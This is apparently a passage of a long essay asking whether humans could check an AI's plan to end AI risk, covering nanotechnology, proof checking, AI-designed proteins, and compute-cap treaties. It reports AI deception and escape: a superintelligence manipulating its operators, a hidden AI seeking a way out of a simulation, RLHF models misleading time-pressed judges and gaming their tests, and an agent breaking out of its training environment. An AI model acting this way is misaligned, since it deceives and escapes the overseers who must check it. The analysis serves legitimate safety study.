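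The physics of an air conditioner can be explained fairly briefly. A liquid absorbs heat when it evaporates, and it evaporates at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. Inside the room, a liquid evaporates in pipes at low pressure and draws heat from the air. A compressor then squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outdoor air, so it gives up its heat outside and becomes liquid again. People in the thirteenth century already cooled water in porous clay jars, which let a little of it seep out and evaporate. A teacher with a working machine and a few weeks could probably have explained it to a good craftsman by starting from the jar.

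So the example shows only that people can fail to understand a design when nobody explains it to them. They might have understood this one with an explanation, and even without one they could have checked that the machine cooled the air by standing in front of it.

But someone who understood the explanation and felt the cold air still wouldn't have known what happens when the machine leaks. Early refrigerators used toxic gases, which sometimes killed people in their homes. Around 1930 chemists introduced CFCs as a safe replacement, and they were safe in a kitchen. Engineers who understood the machines well used CFCs for more than forty years before Molina and Rowland worked out that they could damage the ozone layer.

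Yudkowsky applies the air conditioner analogy to human minds. He thinks people understand their own brains so poorly that a superintelligence could manipulate its operators by methods that would puzzle them even if they saw every step. The analogy fits this case better, because a manipulative AI would have no reason to explain itself, and the operators could test the method only by exposing themselves to it.

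### A challenge to name a checkable act

In the 2022 online discussion of *AGI Ruin*, a reader accepted every point except number 30. The reader argued that checking a mathematical proof can be much easier than finding it, so a dedicated team of security experts should be able to check an AI's output even if the AI was smarter than they were. Yudkowsky thought this assumed an act that nobody could ever produce, and he challenged his readers to name one that only an AI could devise but that humans could check without being reliably fooled.

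The best-developed answer is to ask the AI for a program that simulates the movements of atoms quickly and accurately, and have human engineers use it to design the nanomachine. The engineers wear virtual reality headsets and gloves that let them see and feel the atoms, and each works on one component with standard connections to the others. They simulate each design thousands of times, because heat makes atoms jostle at random and a rare jolt might break the machine.

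The engineers would use the tool to build a scanner that reads a frozen human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Digital copies of alignment researchers could then work much faster than biological humans and might solve alignment before anyone built a lethal AI.

Checking the tool is possible because physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and can apply them slowly to small systems. The proposal includes several checks:

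- Run the new program and a slow, trusted one on the same small systems, and have other software search for cases where they disagree.
- Confirm that the simulated physics is the same at every place and time, as real physics is.
- Require proofs, which a computer can check, that the program conserves energy and momentum and that its errors stay within stated limits.
- Require the program to take the same time on every design, so that it can't steer engineers away from some designs by running slowly.

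The proposal acknowledged that small errors could still grow in a large simulation. The program might also contain a hidden AI that searched for a way out of the computer. The team would therefore have to prove that the hardware and the programming language were secure as well.

Yudkowsky wrote that he'd had to think about the plan for more than five seconds, which he called "a huge victory". In his summary, people ask the AI for design tools so that humans do much of the thinking behind a particular arrangement of atoms and can check the tool piece by piece. He said this addressed a central difficulty, because the AI would find it harder to build harmful machines with the same abilities that people needed for useful ones. But the plan requires an AI that is good enough to write the tool and too poor a strategist to defeat its users through the program alone. The author agreed that this was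 a big unproven assumption, which seemed plausible but was hard to argue for briefly. They had already conceded that being able to check a good answer doesn't make an AI supply one. The AI could claim to lack the computing power.

I find the proposal a serious reply to point 30, though it gains much of its safety from the act it chooses.

A brain scanner stays in a laboratory, unlike GPU hunters, which would have to work in the open. But the scanner wouldn't stop other developers. The acute risk period would end only if the copied researchers then found a way to stop them, and somebody would have to check that method too. Another reader pointed out that such tools only help with problems people could eventually have solved themselves, since people still have to recognize a good design. The tools might also speed up everyone else's AI research.

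### Doubts about nanotechnology

In the comments on Eric Drexler's essay about using superintelligent systems safely, a reader asked Yudkowsky how he knew that his kind of nanotechnology was physically possible. He replied that physics and existing living things make it fairly clear. Weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, so he expects machines with strong chemical bonds throughout to outperform bacteria as airplanes outperform birds.

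Other readers doubted that anyone could develop the technology quickly. One thought Yudkowsky left out the intermediate steps and the enormous amount of laboratory work. Published measurements come from different teams with different equipment and fit many possible worlds, so even a superintelligence might not know which one it was in. Another accepted that a blind self-copying machine was possible but thought one that could seek out computer processors might be far harder to make.

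*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that progress would be slow. Experienced engineers can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because others have already studied every chip on it. Nobody has well-studied parts like these for nanomachines. The laws of physics are known, but simulating a large machine directly from them takes far too much computing power, so engineers rely on approximations that they have to test by experiment. The post concludes that an AI would need first-rate human laboratories to build prototypes and report how they failed.

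A commenter on the post warned that people made the same kind of argument about protein folding in 2008. They doubted that even a superintelligence could predict a protein's shape, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a much more limited AI, later learned to do it for most proteins. Others replied that AlphaFold still makes errors, which would add up in a design with many new parts. One defender of simulation suggested testing a fast method against a slow, accurate one, or against familiar measurements such as how water warms when heated.

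If the skeptics are right, people would see much more of the plan before it was finished, because they would run the experiments, watch the prototypes fail and learn which parts to worry about. But the work would take longer, and a rival might build a lethal AI in the meantime. A superintelligence that could skip the experiments would give people a faster plan but far less chance to learn how it worked. The doubts about nanotechnology are therefore mostly doubts that this pivotal act is available, and they don't provide another that people could check.

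### Whether checking is easier than inventing

Paul Christiano has claimed that checking is much easier than inventing, and when asked for examples, he gave several from science and engineering. People can recognize a good computer science paper that they could not have written. They can tell that quantum mechanics explains the known experiments, even if they could not have discovered it. They can find out whether a new GPU works by running programs on it. He attached conditions to some of these examples. Software, for instance, is easier to check if its author explains it clearly and writes good tests, and if the checker can try it out.

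John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that in many fields the hard part is knowing what to ask. A customer can see that a program runs but may not think to ask whether another programmer could modify it later. Writing an exact statement of what a program should do, so that a computer can check it, often takes as much work as writing the program.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extends this to the things in his house. He thinks that if he studied one at random, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. A chair and desk may be comfortable for an hour and still give their owner a sore neck, because people adjust their posture without noticing. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem if people delegate alignment research to AIs.

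One of Wentworth's examples is the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which he and Christiano had argued over. It blows hot air out of a window, and warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. The owner feels a cold breeze and may not notice that the rest of the home is getting warmer.

Several readers objected that Wentworth had changed the question. Choosing a refrigerator is much easier than building one, even if the buyer ends up with a mediocre one. Christiano's claim is about which task is *easier*, they said, and doesn't require checking to be easy. Wentworth answered that if people's survival depends on a single property they can't check, being able to check everything else doesn't help.

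Wentworth's standard is the relevant one for a pivotal act. People would have to check the act well enough to risk their lives on it, and they may not be able to do that even if checking it is easier than inventing it. But his household examples also show that people do find hidden flaws by living with a product or studying it for long enough, though a pivotal act would allow study but not much living with the result.

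Checking a program can even be harder than writing it. A programmer who writes a program without loops knows that it will finish, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. This gives people a reason to restrict what an AI may give them. They can refuse any program that doesn't come with a proof, as in the simulation proposal, and lose only the good programs that nobody managed to prove safe.

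### Mathematics: checked in a day, explained afterwards

In July 2026 an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a rule never sends two nearby inputs to the same output, then it never sends any two inputs to the same output, however far apart they are. Mathematicians can test whether a rule meets the first condition by calculating a quantity called the Jacobian determinant.

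The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Substituting the zeros shows that the input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). The input (1, −3/2, 13/2) gives the same output, because 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, which makes the first output −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. The Jacobian determinant takes more algebra to check, but it is −2 everywhere. The rule therefore satisfies the conjecture's condition but not its conclusion.

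*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample on July 20, crediting Akhil Mathew with the prompt and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to it. Other people published computer-checked versions the same day.

Finding the example was harder, and a blind search would almost certainly have failed. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that rules of this size could have a determinant with 1,299 terms that all have to cancel, while each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

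Mathematicians soon had an explanation as well. The rule amounts to multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one. A typical cubic expression is a product of three linear ones, and any of the three can serve as the linear factor, so three different inputs give the same output. Tao could explain nearly all of the construction this way. At one step, a complicated-looking shape turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He can confirm this by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it, though mathematicians can know that the conjecture is false without one.

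Most important results need a longer argument than this. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on problems without special structure. The proof checker Lean certified the proof. Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

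Some experts now accept an AI's proof before they have read it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a stronger version of a result he proved in 2016. He presumed that the proof was correct, partly because there was supposedly a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Human reviewers alone give weaker grounds for trust. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

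A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the last, so people can trust a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. They still have to check that the theorem in the computer is the one they care about. That is usually manageable in mathematics, where experts have agreed on definitions.

### Biology: results that work and a discovery nobody understands

Biologists can rarely prove that a design will work, but they can often test it. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could design small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. The models got written guidance on how to run such a project, but they chose where on each target the proteins should attach and which designs to submit. Two outside laboratories made the proteins exactly as submitted, without knowing which model had designed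 them or how it had ranked them.

Of 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 354 (27%) attached to their targets. Among the designs the models ranked first, 49% did. For 14 of the 15 targets, at least one design worked. Nobody determined the structure of any of these proteins in the laboratory, so exactly how they attach is still a prediction. The laboratories could still tell which designs worked, and the ones that failed did no harm.

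Those figures also show why testing parts separately is useful. Suppose a machine needs 20 new proteins, each with a 49% chance of working. If engineers build the whole machine without testing the parts first, the chance that all 20 work is less than one in a million. If they test 30 versions of each part and keep the best, they have a reasonable chance of getting most or all of the parts they need, though the parts might still interfere with one another. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that laboratory work still takes weeks even when an AI has sped up the design.

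AI has also designed whole viruses. In 2025 researchers in California used an AI trained on DNA to write new genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300, and 16 worked. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* says that humans could not have designed these genomes rationally, and that some are different enough from known phages to count as new species. The researchers could check them easily because they grew them in a laboratory on harmless bacteria. If a virus works, it kills the bacteria and the dish clears, but this test doesn't show what the virus would do outside the laboratory, such as in a river.

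In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins and found an enzyme system in phages next to a long run of repeating DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and produced 19 reports for people to review. Laboratory tests confirmed that cells copy the repeats into a set of short RNA molecules. But the team had not shown that the enzyme was active, and in early October the system's function was still unknown.

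Neither people nor the AI knew what the system does, because both lacked the experiments needed to find out. So this isn't an example of AI going beyond human comprehension. If an AI did base a device on such a system, its users could ask for those experiments first.

It has been harder to settle where the discovery came from than whether the DNA is there. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations. Laboratory tests of the enzyme show what the system is, but they can't settle how it was found.

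### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Shin Jinseo's games against KataGo suggest that an expert can learn from a superhuman program and still be surprised by it. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this kind of learning directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

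The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's neural network that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. They then turned each pattern into a set of chess positions.

Four top grandmasters first looked for the best move in some of these positions. They then studied other positions with AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and finally tried a new set. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

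The experiment was small, with only a few dozen positions for each player and no comparison group, so the smallest gain could easily be luck. A "correct" move was the one AlphaZero preferred, so the grandmasters learned to agree with the program. The result shows that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge from examples alone, but not how much of it humans can't learn, because the researchers had discarded patterns that even another program couldn't learn. Experts may therefore be able to follow ideas that an AI can't put into words, if they have enough examples to practice on.

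### Answers that persuade without being right

Explanations are a less reliable aid when an AI has learned to please the people who judge it. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems, and gave them three to ten minutes for each.

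After the training, the model was better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had trained it to deceive, the model had learned to support wrong answers with better-sounding arguments and to write programs that passed the judges' simple tests but failed others. The judges were short of time, so a patient team of specialists might have done better, but the model was weak by the standards of 2026, and a stronger one might be more persuasive.

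Later work suggests asking people to judge advice after they see its results. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Judges who rated the advice right away rewarded chatbots for sounding helpful, even if the product lacked what the customer wanted. The chatbots advised customers better when the researchers instead based the ratings on a simulation of what happened after the purchase. For a plan that people can carry out only once, a simulation is the only hindsight they can have beforehand, and its value depends on how well it matches the world.

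### What a world-scale intervention would lack

People could check the AI results from mathematics and biology because those results had an exact standard of success, a cheap and safe test, or parts that people could try one at a time. A swarm of GPU-destroying machines has some of these features.

| Result | Exact standard of success | Cheap, safe test | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Yes | Yes, by arithmetic | Yes |
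| Designed proteins | For attaching, not for side effects | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes |
| CRISPR-like system | Not yet, as its function is unknown | For some properties | Partly |
| GPU-destroying machines | For destroying GPUs, not for sparing everything else | Only on a small scale | Yes, but not their combined effects |

Engineers could test a machine's motor, chip detector and off switch separately, then release a few machines in a sealed room full of electronics. If n independent trials produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or one in a thousand after 3,000 trials. But at that rate, machines that met a million different situations after release would still fail about a thousand times. The calculation also assumes that conditions outside resemble those in the room. If the machines copy themselves, a single failure might be enough to cause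 a disaster.

No one could write down an exact standard for the whole plan either. "Every GPU stops working" is fairly precise, but a proof checker can't work with a condition as vague as "nothing else of importance goes wrong." People could still set limits on particular dangers, for example by requiring proof that a machine can't copy itself without a chemical that doesn't occur in nature. They would then have less to foresee, though they would have to trust that the deployed machine matched the design in the proof.

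Some of the difficulty comes from acting against people who would resist. If the owners of the chips consented, engineers could try the machines in one building, then in one city, and stop if anything went wrong. They would also hardly need nanomachines, since the owners could switch the chips off. Secrecy and speed rule out such gradual trials, and the plan requires them only because Yudkowsky's example assumes that nobody will agree.

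## Halting or slowing AI development by agreement

If the owners of the world's GPUs agreed to stop building more powerful AI, enforcing the agreement would require inspectors rather than nanotechnology. Ending AI risk could therefore be more like adopting the Montreal Protocol than inventing an unknown technology, but that depends on whether governments could agree to a halt and how long it would last.

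### Yudkowsky's own call for a halt

In March 2023, nine months after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky published an essay in TIME magazine. A group of researchers and executives had just asked AI companies for a six-month pause, and he had not signed their letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to impose an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exception for militaries. They would also shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the limit as training algorithms became more efficient. He thought they should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

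Yudkowsky repeated the demand in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best GPUs from 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI methods should be illegal.

This is consistent with point 30, which covers only acts that people can't go and do right now. A halt needs the consent of the governments and companies involved, but no new discovery. Everyone in the field knows that developers train the strongest AIs on thousands of specialized chips, and anyone can see how taking those chips away would stop the training. Yudkowsky can therefore believe both that nobody could check an AI's plan for saving the world and that people should carry out a plan of their own.

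Yudkowsky can support a halt without giving up his older warning that holding back only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software both stop improving. The falling limit on training and the ban on publishing are meant to stop software from improving. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a halt to solve alignment. One use they suggest for the extra time is making humans more intelligent, to improve the chance that someone solves it.

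A halt to AI development is clearly something humans can understand and check. If it could also end the acute risk period, it would be a counterexample to the claim that humans cannot check any plan strong enough to do so.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, proposes such a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing goes into training an AI, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer).

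| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Not allowed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the upper threshold is a little below the training compute several companies had already used by 2025. People could keep using existing models. Nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous, and Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because they think setting them too high would be a far worse mistake than setting them too low.

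The treaty relies on large training runs needing thousands of expensive chips. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, spies, informants and surprise inspections. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them, the same chokepoints that American export controls use. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inside those facilities, inspectors would check that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. At first, the inspectors would need constant physical access. The coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant devices inside the chips so that it could allow more uses with fewer inspections.

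The treaty would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues list export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disrupting a forbidden project as ways to enforce it. Disruption again relies on threats of sabotage, which governments may or may not be willing to carry out. The United States and China would at first form a council of two and hold power under the treaty, because a small council can change the rules quickly.

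Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. They expect a coalition led by these two countries to attract nearly every other country. In the tipping model, that means their membership would be enough to make staying out worse than joining. This is a reasonable guess, since both countries have a great deal to offer and to withhold, but no earlier treaty has required members to give up anything so valuable.

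Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, might expose secrets to inspectors, and would give authoritarian governments some new opportunities. They thought it would be technically sufficient if it started in 2025, although later progress in AI could weaken it. They say the political will is missing. They also describe a version that countries could adopt in stages.

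### Where the simple rule becomes intricate

"Do not train very large models" is about as simple as "do not make CFCs". The ban on research is harder, but the treaty needs it because better algorithms would gradually undo a limit on computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could tell whether others were obeying the research ban.

Much AI research needs very little hardware. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, of the technical advances behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

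The draft treaty would even allow such clusters. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and half that is realistic. Sixteen of them would perform 10^21 FLOP in about a day and a half, and would cross the treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 in two weeks. The owner would need permission to cross that threshold, but no inspector would be there to notice if they went ahead without it.

However, researchers in industry report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at large scale, and the benefit of several of the most important advances depends on the scale at which developers use them. Anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need a computing cluster large enough to attract attention.

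Governments could also watch the researchers. Scher puts the number of people who matter most for frontier research at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to interview. The paper lists 28 possible ways to detect or prevent forbidden research. Some are quite ordinary:

- Pay informants, as the American financial regulator does. It has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.
- Station full-time inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States has done at nuclear power plants since 1978.
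- Let inspectors demand access to any building at short notice. The treaty on chemical weapons already gives its members this right, but none of them has ever used it.

Other methods don't work well yet. Lie detectors could screen scientists and officials, but researchers have not shown that they are reliable for this. Scher also suggests having an AI read all the code at companies that might break the ban and report only violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Somebody would have to make sure that the AI saw all the code, could not be tricked and was not sabotaging the inspections.

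AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves. They are easy to copy, and small ones run on ordinary computers, so a secret team of AIs would be harder to find than a secret team of people. But few people would object to recording everything an AI does at work, while many would object to being recorded themselves.

Scher deliberately leaves open what research the ban should cover. The boundary would be hard to draw, since a technique that makes a hospital's chatbot cheaper to train may do the same for a far more dangerous model. Someone would have to decide thousands of such cases, and most of the relevant experts work for the companies that would be inspected.

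None of this is beyond human comprehension, because an informed person can follow how each of the 28 methods works, and an institution could divide them among specialists, as an aircraft manufacturer divides its work. It is much less clear how many violations the methods would miss, and reading the treaty more carefully would not answer that. Scher informally estimates that outlawing frontier research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

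### How long a cap on computing would last

Suppose a treaty caps computing at 1/1,000 of the amount needed to build a lethal AI today, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed by a factor of r each year. After t years it has fallen by a factor of r^t, so the cap stops protecting anyone when r^t reaches 1,000, which takes ln(1000)/ln(r) years.

| Yearly improvement (r) | Cap 100 times below the lethal level | Cap 1,000 times below it |
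|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

Setting the cap ten times lower buys only about two more years if r is 3. Slowing the algorithms has a much larger effect.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given performance in language models had halved roughly every eight months. That makes r about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Their data stop in 2023, and there are signs that progress has sped up since. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter, guesses in a discussion under backslashN's Shortform (2026) that techniques introduced in 2026 alone make computing about three times as effective. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that an employee of the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, thinks such savings are a very large part of the recent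 acceleration in AI research. Nobody has shown that r is as high as 10, but it might reach that if AIs take over the search for better algorithms.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. Companies usually keep such figures secret. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AIs did more of the research.

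The draft treaty's upper threshold is therefore only about 100 times lower than the computing used to train some of the year's best models. Those models have not destroyed the world, so the lethal level for 2026 is presumably higher, but nobody knows by how much. If it were 10^27, the treaty's cap would last 6.3 years at an r of 3. If a slightly better model trained with 10^26 would be lethal, the cap would last only 4.2 years.

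backslashN called the news really bad for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* was one example. It would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that governments would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects must be easier than the plan assumes, so that a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed. McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more, and what matters is how much computing the dangerous abilities need. By Nesov's guess, a developer with all the latest techniques would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Claude Fable 5.0, far more than the treaty would allow.

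The coalition could keep lowering the cap, as Yudkowsky proposed in TIME, but owners could ignore it if inspectors didn't know about their clusters. Sixteen H100s running for a year can do about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the lethal level is now 10^27, that is 4,000 times too little, but at an r of 3 it would be enough in about seven and a half years. To prevent this, governments would have to find smaller and smaller clusters, until they were monitoring the computers in people's homes.

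The ban on research is supposed to prevent this by lowering r. If outlawing the research cut the effort to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, 6.3 years would become 63. At 1% it would be more than 600 years, but that figure mostly reflects the assumption of proportional slowing. Research doesn't slow in exact proportion to the number of researchers, especially if the remaining ones have AIs working for them.

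A cap that works postpones the danger, and a research ban that works could postpone it for decades, but neither removes it permanently. The acute risk period ends, by definition, only when something reliably prevents a lethal AI, and a treaty does that only as long as it holds. The delay would make a lasting difference if people used it to solve alignment or to build defenses that did not depend on the cap.

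### Slowing down step by step

Perhaps no single agreement has to be enough on its own. Critch thinks many institutions could reach a pivotal outcome together, each doing its own part, and calls this a *pivotal process*. Paul Christiano goes further in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, arguing that no particular act needs to be pivotal. AI systems that behave well could help with alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous a badly aligned system is, and take up the opportunities that a rogue AI would otherwise exploit. For example, if ordinary AIs have already fixed most flaws in the world's software, a rogue AI has fewer ways to break into computers.

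People could judge each of these steps separately and change course if one went wrong, so they would need much less of the foresight that makes a single great act so hard to check. But small steps don't help if the danger arrives before enough of them have been taken, and Christiano assumes that the well-behaved AIs come first. Although people can understand each of his steps, any claim about their combined effect is a forecast about the whole world.

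In 2026, people inside the AI companies began to ask for something similar. In July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He said AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and progress would still feel fast after a slowdown.

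Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's first essay. Karpf agrees that competition for profit makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals at the time and preparing to go public. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also benefit from it, because a slowdown tends to preserve its lead.

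Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, discusses five of them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The principles also include a speed limit to prevent AIs from taking over the whole job of improving AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job, without really arguing for it. Anthropic also took some voluntary steps, including, according to Nesov, postponing a large training run to January 2027.

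On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The companies could raise a limit as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

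If people never learned to monitor the models well enough, the first limit would become a permanent halt, provided that everyone respected it. Compliance is the weak point, because the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In the tipping model, the penalty for staying out is zero. In September, OpenAI temporarily suspended work on its strongest models when an agent broke out of its closed training environment, and Altman and Brockman say that this hurt the company's competitive position. This shows that a company will sometimes stop on its own, but that competition makes companies unwilling to stop for long.

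### The dispute over pretraining loss

Limiting a model's ability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, which is called pretraining. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, reward it for solving problems and behaving well. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage, so lower is better. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale. Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that developers should use this measure to set shared safety standards.

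To start the process, Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics once it had fallen to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Loss is a better basis for limits than FLOP in one respect, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. If a new method produces an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computing, the FLOP count falls but the loss stays the same. A cap on loss would therefore not become less effective as algorithms improve, as the treaty's FLOP cap does.

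A limit based on loss has a different loophole, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, pointed out on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised OpenAI for sharing its data and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but he saw three drawbacks to such a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. Developers can change it by training on different data or formatting the test differently. And if only the first stage of training has a limit, companies will put their effort into the later stages, which may be more dangerous.

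Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show the first problem clearly. The ability scores come from Anthropic's own index, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists them with the losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of changes made after pretraining. A rule against training models to a loss below 0.88 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

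Mowshowitz sees the pattern over a longer period in OpenAI's data. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time, apart from one larger model, came from the later stages. A cap just below GPT-4's loss would have slowed very little of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would now restrict much more.

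In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. He found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, so an advance that would have taken five years would take nearly ten. Ivanov doubts that the figure would stay the same under a real cap, since companies would have more reason to work on the later stages.

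Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic, and only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Kaplan suggests tracking overall ability along with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside evaluators work inside the companies.

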